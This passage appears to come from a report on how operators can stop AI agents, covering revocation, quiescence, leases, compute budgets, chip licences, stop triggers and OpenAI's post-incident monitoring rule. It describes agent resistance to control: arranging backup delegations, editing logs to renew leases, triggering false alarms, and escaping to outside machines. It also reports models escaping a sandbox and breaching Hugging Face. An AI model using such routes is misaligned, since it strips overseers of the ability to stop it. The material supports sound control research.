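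*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that when a link in a chain of delegation is withdrawn, an agent should lose its authority only if every chain leading to it includes that link. To find which agents to stop, a program can list all the agents that have authority, remove the link, list them again and see which are missing.

The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones on 1,960 withdrawals, using delegations recorded from workflows in LangGraph. Stopping every agent below the withdrawn link wrongly stopped a shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid delegation. Searching only one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should also have affected another organisation. They designed the workflows themselves, so the counts don't measure how often these errors happen in practice.

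When the firm withdraws several delegations at once, a program that considers them one at a time can leave an agent running with no valid permission. If the firm withdraws both of the address checker's delegations, for example, the program will find each time that the other delegation still supports the agent, so the address checker will keep running. To prevent this, the program has to remove both links before it makes the second list.

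The proposed rule suits an ordinary change, such as ending one department's use of a shared agent. It is wrong for an agent the firm no longer trusts, because a resisting agent could arrange a second delegation that lets its helpers keep their permissions after the first is withdrawn. In that case, the firm should withdraw every permission the agent holds and everything it has delegated. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that revoking all of an agent's authority is appropriate when, for instance, someone has stolen its key. Their method does not specify how the withdrawal reaches the services that must enforce it.

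### Services that remember old permissions

Gates and outside services often store a copy of a permission so that they don't have to look it up for every request. A stored copy can remain usable after the firm has withdrawn the original. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
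3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving server checks and stores the message.
5. Every gate starts refusing the old permission.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

An operator who sees a success message at the third or fourth stage might assume that the agent has stopped. To test this, the researchers set up eight gates behind two receiving servers and cut the connection between one server and its four gates. That server still acknowledged and stored each withdrawal. In all 30 rounds, 112 of 225 later calls went through and changed a file or a database. The researchers had assigned 112 calls to the isolated gates, so the figure measures the effect of this fault, not how often it occurs.

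They also ran a live agent, using GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks. When the withdrawal reached the gate, the gate refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something. A short lease would have limited the damage, because an isolated gate would have begun refusing calls when its stored permission expired, without needing a message.

### When nothing more can happen

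Some actions can still take effect after every gate has started refusing new requests. Suppose the office agent asks the bank on Monday to make a payment on Friday, and the firm stops the agent on Tuesday. If the bank checks the agent's permission only when it accepts the request, the payment will still go out on Friday. *A* is then four days instead of 20 seconds in the formula for the longest time to stop.

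Quiescence is the point at which no action derived from the withdrawn authority can still take effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a stop don't establish it. A job could still be waiting in a queue even after a service has acknowledged a cancellation, the agent's process has ended and the firm has revoked the agent's access token. Timers, reservations and automatic retries can also lead to later actions under the withdrawn authority. Zhu and Wang note that cancellation is cooperative in the Model Context Protocol, so it doesn't prove that the underlying work has stopped.

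Their procedure for reaching quiescence has four main steps:

1. A central record retires the old authority, so nobody can use it to issue new permissions.
2. Every service that can produce an outside effect installs a fence, a rule that rejects the old authority at the moment of action, even for jobs the service accepted earlier.
3. Each service reports which actions got through before its fence and what work remains.
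4. A separate checker compares the reports and accounts for every message between services.

The last step matters because one service can report an empty queue just before it sends a job, and another can do the same just before it receives that job. Both reports are true, but the job is still in transit. The checker declares quiescence only if it can account for everything. If it finds live work, it returns "not quiescent". If information is missing, it returns "indeterminate", even after a long silence.

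In both of Zhu and Wang's tests that used the full procedure, the fence blocked an action that the agent had already scheduled. The action still took effect in both tests that used only cancellation, and in the one test that retired the authority but installed no fence. The tests ran on local software with simulated effects, so they support the procedure's logic but don't show that real banks or cloud services could follow it. If a service offers no way to inspect, block or expire its pending jobs, the firm can't establish quiescence for work sent there. The simplest precaution is to forbid the office agent from scheduling payments. Otherwise the bank would have to check the agent's permission again on the day of payment.

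Quiescence doesn't undo what has already happened, and it applies only to the authority the firm has withdrawn. The address checker can keep working for purchasing as long as it uses purchasing's permission, not the office agent's.

### Agents that replace or copy themselves

An agent that can change its own software may start a new version of itself or run several copies. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how this can multiply the agent's authority. If an agent with a budget of 100 makes two copies that each inherit the same limit, the copies can spend 200 together while each passes a check of its own spending.

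If a replacement starts before the old version stops, a crash between the two steps leaves both running. Restoring an old version from a backup may also restore a permission that the firm has since revoked. A copy that was offline when permissions were withdrawn may return with a stored permission that nobody has cancelled.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping an external record of every version of an agent and its permissions. The record switches the old version off and the new one on in a single step, and divides a budget between copies instead of duplicating it. Withdrawing a permission also withdraws it from all later versions and copies, including those that were offline, and a restored version counts as a new agent that needs fresh authorisation. Their prototype made the intended decision in all 32 test cases, which they designed themselves. The method assumes that every protected action passes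 through a gate that checks the record.

Copying a lease doesn't change its expiry time, so a hundred copies of the office agent would all lose access to the firm's bank account at the same time. Until then, they could make many more payments than one agent could, unless the gate also limited their combined spending. A copy that has moved to someone else's computer and opened its own accounts doesn't need the firm's lease. Stopping it would require controls that others operate, such as chip licences, which limit how long a processor can work without renewed permission.

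### Who grants the renewal

A lease gives little protection if the agent can influence its renewal. For example, if a program renews the lease whenever the agent's log shows no errors, an agent that can edit the log can keep itself running indefinitely. Adding more approvers doesn't help if the agent controls them all, a problem that Zhu and Wang call self-certification. They require approvals to come from sources outside the agent's control, and they don't count several names under one controller as independent.

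Deochake's design has a related weakness when the parent agent itself resists. He keeps the key that signs heartbeats in protected hardware so that an attacker can't copy it. But a parent that is still running can keep producing heartbeats, and software that has taken over the parent might be able to request signatures without reading the key. The design works once someone has shut the parent down. To stop a parent that resists, the operator needs to control the top-level heartbeat from a separate system.

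An automatic heartbeat shows only that a program is running. If the bookkeeper falls ill, the program will keep renewing the agent's lease, so a dead man's switch has to depend on a person. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes access tokens that last five minutes by default and have a limit on renewals. The office firm could let its program renew the 90-second lease for up to four hours, with no lease running past that mark. The bookkeeper would then have to confirm that the agent should continue.

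The bookkeeper would have to give only two or three confirmations a day, so she would be more likely to check the payments before each one. She should check them in the bank's records, because a summary written by the agent could hide a problem that should end its lease.

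## Limiting compute, from spending caps to chip licences

Besides using a lease to limit how long an agent can act, an operator can set a compute budget to limit how much processing it can use. Firms already set compute budgets on their accounts with model providers. Researchers have also proposed building them into AI chips, partly because an account-level budget can't stop an agent that has moved to someone else's computers.

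### Where the counter sits

The office firm could tell its agent to use no more than two million tokens a day, but this wouldn't enforce the limit. An agent can also respond badly to such an instruction, as Kimi K3 did when it hurried to finish its task before the budget ran out. Enforcing a budget requires a counter outside the model and a way to refuse further work.

| Where the counter sits | What it can count | How an agent could avoid it |
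|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tokens, calls, money | Edit the harness, or call the model with another key |
| Operating system's scheduler, which shares out processor time | Processor time | Run the work on another computer |
| Model provider or cloud account | Tokens, money | Use another account |
| Chip | Clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy | Use chips that have no counter, or obtain a false licence |

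A counter in the chip is the hardest for an agent to reach, but it also provides the least information about the work, which makes it hard to distinguish an invoice run from a weather forecast.

Runaway spending is a familiar problem even with agents that nobody suspects of resisting control. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of it from 2023 to 2026. In one, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Khan looked for projects with this problem, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

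### Setting money aside before each call

A counter that looks at the cost only after each call will let through the call that breaks the limit. A safer method sets aside the highest possible cost first:

1. The harness works out the most a call could cost, from the length of the input and the maximum length it will allow for the output.
2. The counter subtracts that amount from the remaining budget. If too little remains, it refuses the call.
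3. The provider runs the model and reports how many tokens it used.
4. The counter returns the unused amount to the budget.
5. If the connection fails and nobody can tell what the call used, the counter keeps the whole amount. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, follows this rule.

Khan tested this method, which sets money aside first, on an agent stuck in a retry loop. It never exceeded the spending cap, while five existing tools did so in all 30 of their runs. A four-line counter using the same cost estimates worked just as well for a single agent.

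Limiting the number of steps an agent may take does not reliably limit its spending, because one step can cost far more than another. Many frameworks have step limits, and developers sometimes rely on them to control costs. In Khan's tests, spending under step limits far exceeded a money cap, reaching 1,395% of it in the worst case.

Khan's default estimates are cautious, setting aside four to six times the real cost, so an agent near its limit may have to stop while it still has money left. Counting the tokens exactly avoids most of this waste but adds one or two seconds to each call. Khan's method may also miss some of the cost of reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for that text, but the limit on output length may not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

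### How far spending can overshoot

The firm can also set a spending cap with the company that supplies the model. The supplier tracks the spending, so an agent that has taken over the harness can't edit the count, but the count may lag behind actual use. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that the company's project spending caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime.

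If an agent spends at a rate *r*, the cap takes effect after a delay *d*, and the calls already under way will cost *c*, the overshoot is

*o* = *rd* + *c*

Suppose a fault makes the office agent start one sub-agent after another until they use £12 of processing a minute. With a ten-minute delay and £20 of calls under way, a £100 cap produces a bill of £100 + £120 + £20 = £240. If the provider also limited the firm to £2 a minute, the delay would add only £20. The firm could then set the cap low enough to allow for the overshoot. Without a rate limit, it can't know how much to allow, because more sub-agents mean a larger overshoot.

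A spending cap also stops less than its name suggests. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* sets out several rules that make sense for controlling costs but cause trouble for anyone using the cap as a stop:

- Requests already in progress run to completion.
- The cap covers one service in one project. Persistent computing and storage resources keep running.
- The cap lifts automatically at the start of the next month.
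- Someone with billing permission can lift it sooner, and it then won't trigger again that month unless they raise the limit.
- Moving the project to another billing account lifts the cap as well.

An agent that reached its cap on 30 June could therefore resume on 1 July without anyone's approval, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. The firm should deny the agent billing permissions and cancel its key whenever it reaches the cap.

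### One budget for many agents

An agent that gives each sub-agent a full copy of its budget multiplies the total, as Zhu and Wang warned. Sharing one counter avoids this, but only if the sub-agents can't use it at the same moment. If £10 remains and two sub-agents each try to make an £8 call, both can read the counter, find enough money, and together spend £16. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when the program locked the counter while each sub-agent checked it and reserved money.

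Another solution is to divide the budget, so that a parent agent loses whatever it gives to a sub-agent. Khan wrote a version in the programming language Rust, where a program won't compile if its code spends a budget after giving it away.

*Agent libOS* charges each piece of work to the agent that did it and to every agent above it. Suppose the firm's limit is £100, the office agent's is £40 and each sub-agent's is £10. A sub-agent's £2 call must fit within all three limits. Even if the office agent started a thousand sub-agents, they could spend only £40 between them.

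### The harm that a small budget allows

A request to pay £50,000 takes no more processing than a request to pay £50. If each payment request costs the office agent 2p, a £1 budget covers 50 payments, or £250,000 at £5,000 each. The most harm an agent can do within its budget is the number of actions the budget covers multiplied by the worst harm from one action. A compute budget limits only the number, so the firm still needs a gate to limit the size of each payment and who receives it. Limiting the number also doesn't help when a single action, such as publishing a password, does unacceptable harm.

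Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a budget for irreversible harm. Before each action, a program outside the agent estimates the loss likely to remain after any refund or repair, and deducts it from an allowance that all the agents share. They simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a firm willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A price alert then gave every agent a reason to buy at the same time. Each order passed its own check, but together they exposed the firm to an average of 2.4 times its limit. With a thousand agents, the exposure reached 48 times the limit.

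The shared allowance kept every run within the limit but let through only about 14% of the orders in the rush. Under a simpler rule that halted the agents once losses reached the limit, final losses were 1.03 times the limit when reports arrived instantly and 2.2 times when they arrived late. The allowance relies on estimates, so the real loss can still exceed the limit if the program treats a final payment as refundable or fails to account for many orders depending on the same price.

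### Chips that need a licence

Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline and in an unknown location. A chip that stops unless it receives permission avoids that problem.

Kulp and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called offline licensing, in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once it has used its allowance.

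Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that runs in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. It counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because all AI chips can track them and they correspond closely to time in use. The scheme works as follows:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names the chip, the number of clock cycles it may run and a licence number.
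2. When the chip starts, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The firmware records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to the meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

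Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days. The regulator would stop the chip by issuing no more licences.

The chip could still use the rest of its current licence and any others its owner had saved. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones. The scheme guarantees that, after regulators issue the last licence, a chip can do only as much work as its unused licences allow, provided that the meter counts correctly, the chip can't run without it, and only regulators can sign licences.

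### Thousands of switches in one chip

A firmware lock has few points of failure, so a skilled attacker with physical access might need to defeat only one of them. Petrie's later design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each chip. Each block performs some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own allowance:

1. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on.
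2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops working, which makes the chip's results useless.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas one successful attack is usually enough to breach a computer system. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

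The two designs deal with the main attacks in different ways:

| Attack | Firmware design | Built-in design |
|---|---|---|
| Use a licence twice | The chip keeps a record of used licences in protected memory | Each licence works only with a new random number |
| Load different firmware | The chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, and refuses old versions | The blocks don't rely on firmware to enforce the limit |
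| Disturb the voltage, or use a laser, so that a check fails | One successful attack may be enough | The attack has to work on thousands of separate circuits |
| Alter the circuits physically | The design offers little protection | The attacker needs thousands of precise changes per chip |
| Avoid the parts of the chip that check the allowance | Designers tie the checks to operations the chip needs often | Auditors confirm that every route through the chip passes several blocks |
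| Add a secret flaw during design or manufacture | Outside reviewers test the firmware | Auditors inspect the design and take sample chips apart |

An owner can also keep exploiting a flaw in the manufacturer's firmware by never installing the fix.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block to include defences against voltage attacks and against attempts to read secrets from its power use. Reading secrets is less of a danger in Petrie's main design, because the blocks contain only a public key, which anyone may know. Voltage attacks are a fair concern, and using larger blocks to defend against them would take up more of the chip. An alternative is a single guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect, but defeating it would unlock the whole chip.

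### Stolen keys, lost keys and lost connections

Both designs depend on the people who hold the keys for signing licences. A thief with the private key could license every chip that has the matching public key. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the public key with an update. Petrie's built-in design fixes the public key in the circuits, so the thief could license those chips for as long as they work. He suggests using different keys for different batches to limit how many chips a stolen key could license.

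If the key were lost, nobody could renew the licences and the chips would shut down permanently. Backups in several places guard against this, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Requiring signatures from, say, any three of five key holders reduces both risks, because a thief would need three keys and licences could still be renewed if two were lost.

Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences on a storage device before the old ones expire. The drawback, as with any long lease, is that shutdown takes longer.

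### Slowing a chip down

Stopping a chip also stops any harmless work on it, so *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that slow AI work by restricting the chip's fast memory. The paper assumes that the AI model itself may be an attacker that can control all the software but can't alter the hardware.

In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the strongest restrictions cut performance by up to 80%, so that a task took five times as long. The circuits took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. Reducing the memory's size slowed the reading of a prompt but hardly affected the writing of a reply, while adding delays did the reverse.

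Slowing the chip would give people more time to investigate, but it is a poor substitute for stopping it, because an agent running at a fifth of its usual speed can still send a harmful payment.

### What exists in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related controls on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The controls most useful for stopping an agent running on unknown chips are among the less developed.

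| Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider cuts off a customer | Currently deployable |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| The chip counts its operations securely | Requires research and development |
| The chip has a built-in off-switch | Requires research and development |
| An authority disables chips remotely | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
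| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative |

Shipped chips already have some of the parts that licensing would need. The H100 counts operations and power use, accepts only signed firmware and can produce signed reports about its own state. But its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Its security features also don't protect the processor from physical attack. Intel On Demand sets a commercial precedent by selling licences that unlock extra features on a chip.

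In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering in hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread. On those figures, a project starting now would take five and a half to eight years.

American lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chip. The third method times a chip's replies to known servers, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated it on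 H100s. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could implement them.

Senator Banks's office reported in July 2026 that the Chip Security Act would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, when Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), expected the final text in December. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to start requiring security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman also criticises it for allowing "periodic" inspections, which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

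The act would not create a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring one. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a provision for officials to study whether chips need further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch. For now, cutting off a cloud account is the only one of these methods that an operator can rely on.

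### Abuse, faults and older chips

Whoever controls the licences could use them against people who have done nothing dangerous. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that would let a few chip-making states, above all the United States, switch off other countries' computers. A government could also use such a system to suppress research. Misuse would do the most harm in a worldwide scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would use licences and built-in limits to pause the training of very powerful models.

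Supporters answer that licences could require signatures from several governments. If every government had to sign, any one of them could shut down all the chips by refusing. If three out of five signatures were enough, no government could abuse that power alone, but a justified shutdown would need three governments to refuse. Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail.

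A second worry is that the switch will disable chips by accident or give attackers a new target. Suppose each of a chip's 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during its lifetime. About 1% of chips would then have at least one block fail, which is a lot of chips in a large data centre. Petrie replies that manufacturers already manage this risk for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip. Attackers can't switch a block off with a forged message, because blocks respond only to valid licences. But they could shut the chips down by blocking the delivery of licences for long enough. A hospital that depended on the chips would need a backup, as it would for a power cut.

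The last objection is that millions of chips without a switch are already in use. Petrie's firmware version could reach some of them through an update, which governments could require by law or make a condition of buying more chips. Smugglers would ignore the update, but their chips would matter less over time. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, the older chips would provide about a sixteenth of the total after 40 months.

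This reply works better for large training projects, which need many thousands of chips, than for a single escaped agent. Petrie's stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. His proposal is not meant to stop an agent that could run on a few older chips, or a few that someone had laboriously unlocked.

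## Who or what orders the stop, and at which level

An operator can use gates, leases and compute budgets to stop an agent, but something has to trigger the stop. A person can order it, an alarm can start it automatically, or it can happen when an expected approval doesn't arrive. Someone also has to choose the level at which to act. An operator could cancel one agent's bank key or cut the power to a data centre, but cutting the power also halts the work of everyone else who uses the building.

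### A person, an alarm or a missing approval

| Trigger | If the responsible person is away | If the agent blocks messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's order | The agent carries on | The agent carries on | People notice late or hesitate |
| An automatic alarm | The agent stops only if the alarm controls the stop directly | The agent carries on, unless silence also counts as an alarm | False alarms, and harm that the alarm doesn't measure |
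| A missing approval | The agent stops | The agent stops | A network fault or a late approval stops useful work |

People can recognise problems nobody planned for, but they don't always act on them. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

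Training doesn't remove the problem. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach to the runway is unstable, for example because they are coming in too fast. Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

An alarm responds without delay and can pick up patterns that a person checking a few times a day would miss. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of the cases in which an agent drifted across a boundary, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. However, an alarm responds only to what its designers chose to measure. If it measured only the size of each payment the office agent made, it would miss a long series of small payments to a fraudulent supplier.

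The best arrangement is to use all three triggers and let any one of them stop the agent. If the bookkeeper would miss 30% of serious faults and an alarm would miss 20%, together they would miss only 6%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if both rely on a log the agent can edit, one false entry could defeat both, and the lease too if its renewal depends on the same log.

### When a stop is worth its cost

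Suppose that stopping an agent costs *C*, that the harm it might do would cost *H*, and that the harm will follow with probability *p* if the agent keeps running. Letting it run costs *pH* on average, so stopping is cheaper when *pH* is greater than *C*. The operator should therefore stop the agent when

*p* > *C*/*H*

If a stop costs $50,000 and the harm would cost $10 million, the operator should stop the agent once the chance of harm reaches 50,000/10,000,000, or 0.5%. If the chance were exactly 0.5% each time, on average 199 out of 200 stops would turn out to be unnecessary, and the policy would still break even.

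The rule assumes that the stop prevents all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, because some payments have already gone out, the threshold doubles to 1%. The threshold depends just as much on the estimate of the harm. If the true figure is $1 million, the threshold is 5%. The cost of stopping should include damage to other people, such as suppliers who are paid late or patients whose hospital loses a service. A firm that a $10 million loss would bankrupt should use a lower threshold than this rule gives, because the rule considers only average losses.

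The person deciding may also face different costs from everyone else. If the operator would pay for only $1 million of the $10 million harm, its own threshold for ordering a stop is 5%, ten times the threshold that counts the harm to all the victims. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. This is an argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a stop, or for making the company pay for the harm it causes.

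### How many false alarms to accept

Serious harm is rare, so most alarms will be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose one run in 10,000 would cause the $10 million harm, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true ones. Each alarm then has about a 0.9% chance of being real, which is above the 0.5% threshold. Stopping at every alarm would cost about $5 million and prevent an average of $9 million of harm.

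If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 0.45%. Stopping at every alarm would cost just over $10 million, more than the harm it would prevent. The operator would need a better monitor or a cheaper way to stop runs.

A cheaper stop is often easier to arrange. If pausing the agent during an investigation costs $5,000, the threshold for pausing falls to 0.05%, and a full shutdown can wait until the investigation finds something. This works only if none of the agent's actions can take effect during the pause.

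These sums leave out the effect of false alarms on people. After a hundred false alarms, the bookkeeper may dismiss the next one without looking. An agent that resists being stopped could exploit this by setting off false alarms until someone raises the threshold or switches off the monitor.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI set out its new monitoring procedure the following month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

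1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available written reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing concerning activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
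4. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on continuing, so responders can pause because they are uncertain, without having to show that harm is likely. This fits the threshold rule, because a low threshold means stopping long before anyone is sure.

But the published rule still relies on people to carry out the pause, and it provides for no automatic stop if nobody answers the page. A timer that paused the activity after 30 minutes unless a responder had cleared the alarm would close this gap, because the pause would then depend on a missing approval instead of a person's order. OpenAI may be moving toward automatic stops, since *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the company's end goal.

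The two 30-minute periods could also add up to an hour. At six payments a minute, the office agent could make 360 payments in that time. The firm should therefore pause the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, because a pause does the firm little harm. OpenAI's threshold may reasonably be higher, since an unnecessary pause could interrupt a large and expensive training run.

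Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring during all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. For its Astra models, which may have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the July incident. The company reports that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also cites research showing that a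 model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives, so a monitor that relies on it can miss an agent that is hiding something.

Better alarms wouldn't have solved the whole problem. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the team's finding was. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

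### Checking who gave the order

A false stop order can itself be an attack. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The planted stop orders in ShutdownMod exploited the same weakness.

Perez recommends that a system independent of the agent check who sent a stop order and whether the sender has the authority to order that particular stop. The office agent's gate could check stop orders the way it checks the bookkeeper's approvals, accepting only those signed with a key that authorised staff hold.

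Strict checks can also keep out the person best placed to help. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. By contrast, anyone can stop an escalator, though London's railway byelaws set a fine for doing so without good reason. After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California took a middle course, letting any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one.

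For most agents, it makes sense to let many people pause them but only a few restart them. A mistaken pause of the office agent delays some invoices, whereas a mistaken restart could let an attacker resume making payments. The firm could give every employee a pause button and require signatures from both the bookkeeper and a manager to restart the agent. If suddenly stopping an agent would endanger people, the pause needs tighter control too.

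### Six levels at which a stop can act

Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out that the owner of a stop control may not be the system's developer. Each level allows both narrow and broad stops. The table applies this approach to the office agent and draws on Perez's account of who controls each part.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What can continue |
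|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model provider | Block the firm's account | Withdraw the model from all customers | The harness can carry out requests the model has already made |
| Harness | The firm or its cloud company | End the agent's process | Shut down the server and every other program on it | Someone, or the agent, can start another copy elsewhere |
| Credentials | The firm and services such as the bank | Cancel the agent's payment key | Suspend all the firm's accounts | Anything the agent can do without those keys |
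| Network | The firm's network administrator or internet provider | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Programs on the agent's own machine |
| Data centre | The data centre's operator or electricity supplier | Disconnect one machine | Cut power to the whole building | Payments and messages that other services have already accepted |
| Chip | The chip's maker or a regulator, if the chip needs a licence | Withhold one chip's licence | Withhold the licences of a large group of chips | Work on chips that need no licence |

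The firm should usually start with the credentials. Cancelling the payment key prevents the most serious harm, affects no other customer and works whatever the model or harness does next. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that does this. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), it blocks the credentials the agent needs and lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can be true only for credentials the product controls.

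Broad stops harm people uninvolved in the incident, but an operator may have to use one because nobody has built a narrower stop. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

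Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that someone issuing a stop order may have to answer: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The office firm can answer most of these before an emergency by listing each account, its owner and an emergency contact, and by agreeing with the bank on how quickly the bank will act.

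### An agent on machines its operator doesn't control

Hall reports Vermeer's view that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that a global stop would be almost impossible. The difficulty begins when an agent moves to machines its operator doesn't own, because the operator can no longer end its process and may not know where it is running.

Some stops still work if the agent depends on other people's services. A provider can refuse the requests an agent sends to a model on its servers, but this won't stop an agent that has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, to a machine it controls. The firm can still cancel its own keys, which protects its bank account but doesn't affect accounts the agent has opened elsewhere.

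The agent's targets can also defend themselves. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. Any service can block an account or address that is attacking it. But blocking ends only that attack, and the agent can turn to a less well-defended target.

Investigators who locate the machines can ask the hosting company to switch them off or, in some countries, ask a court to order it. Courts have helped to take down botnets, networks of computers that criminals control remotely. Detecting the threat, finding the machines and obtaining the order all take time, and the harm may continue meanwhile.

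Stopping an agent spread across many countries would require many owners of the machines it runs on to cooperate. The nearest precedent is Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said the group couldn't force anyone to act, because people would simply leave. An AI agent could be harder to contain than a worm if it changed its methods in response.

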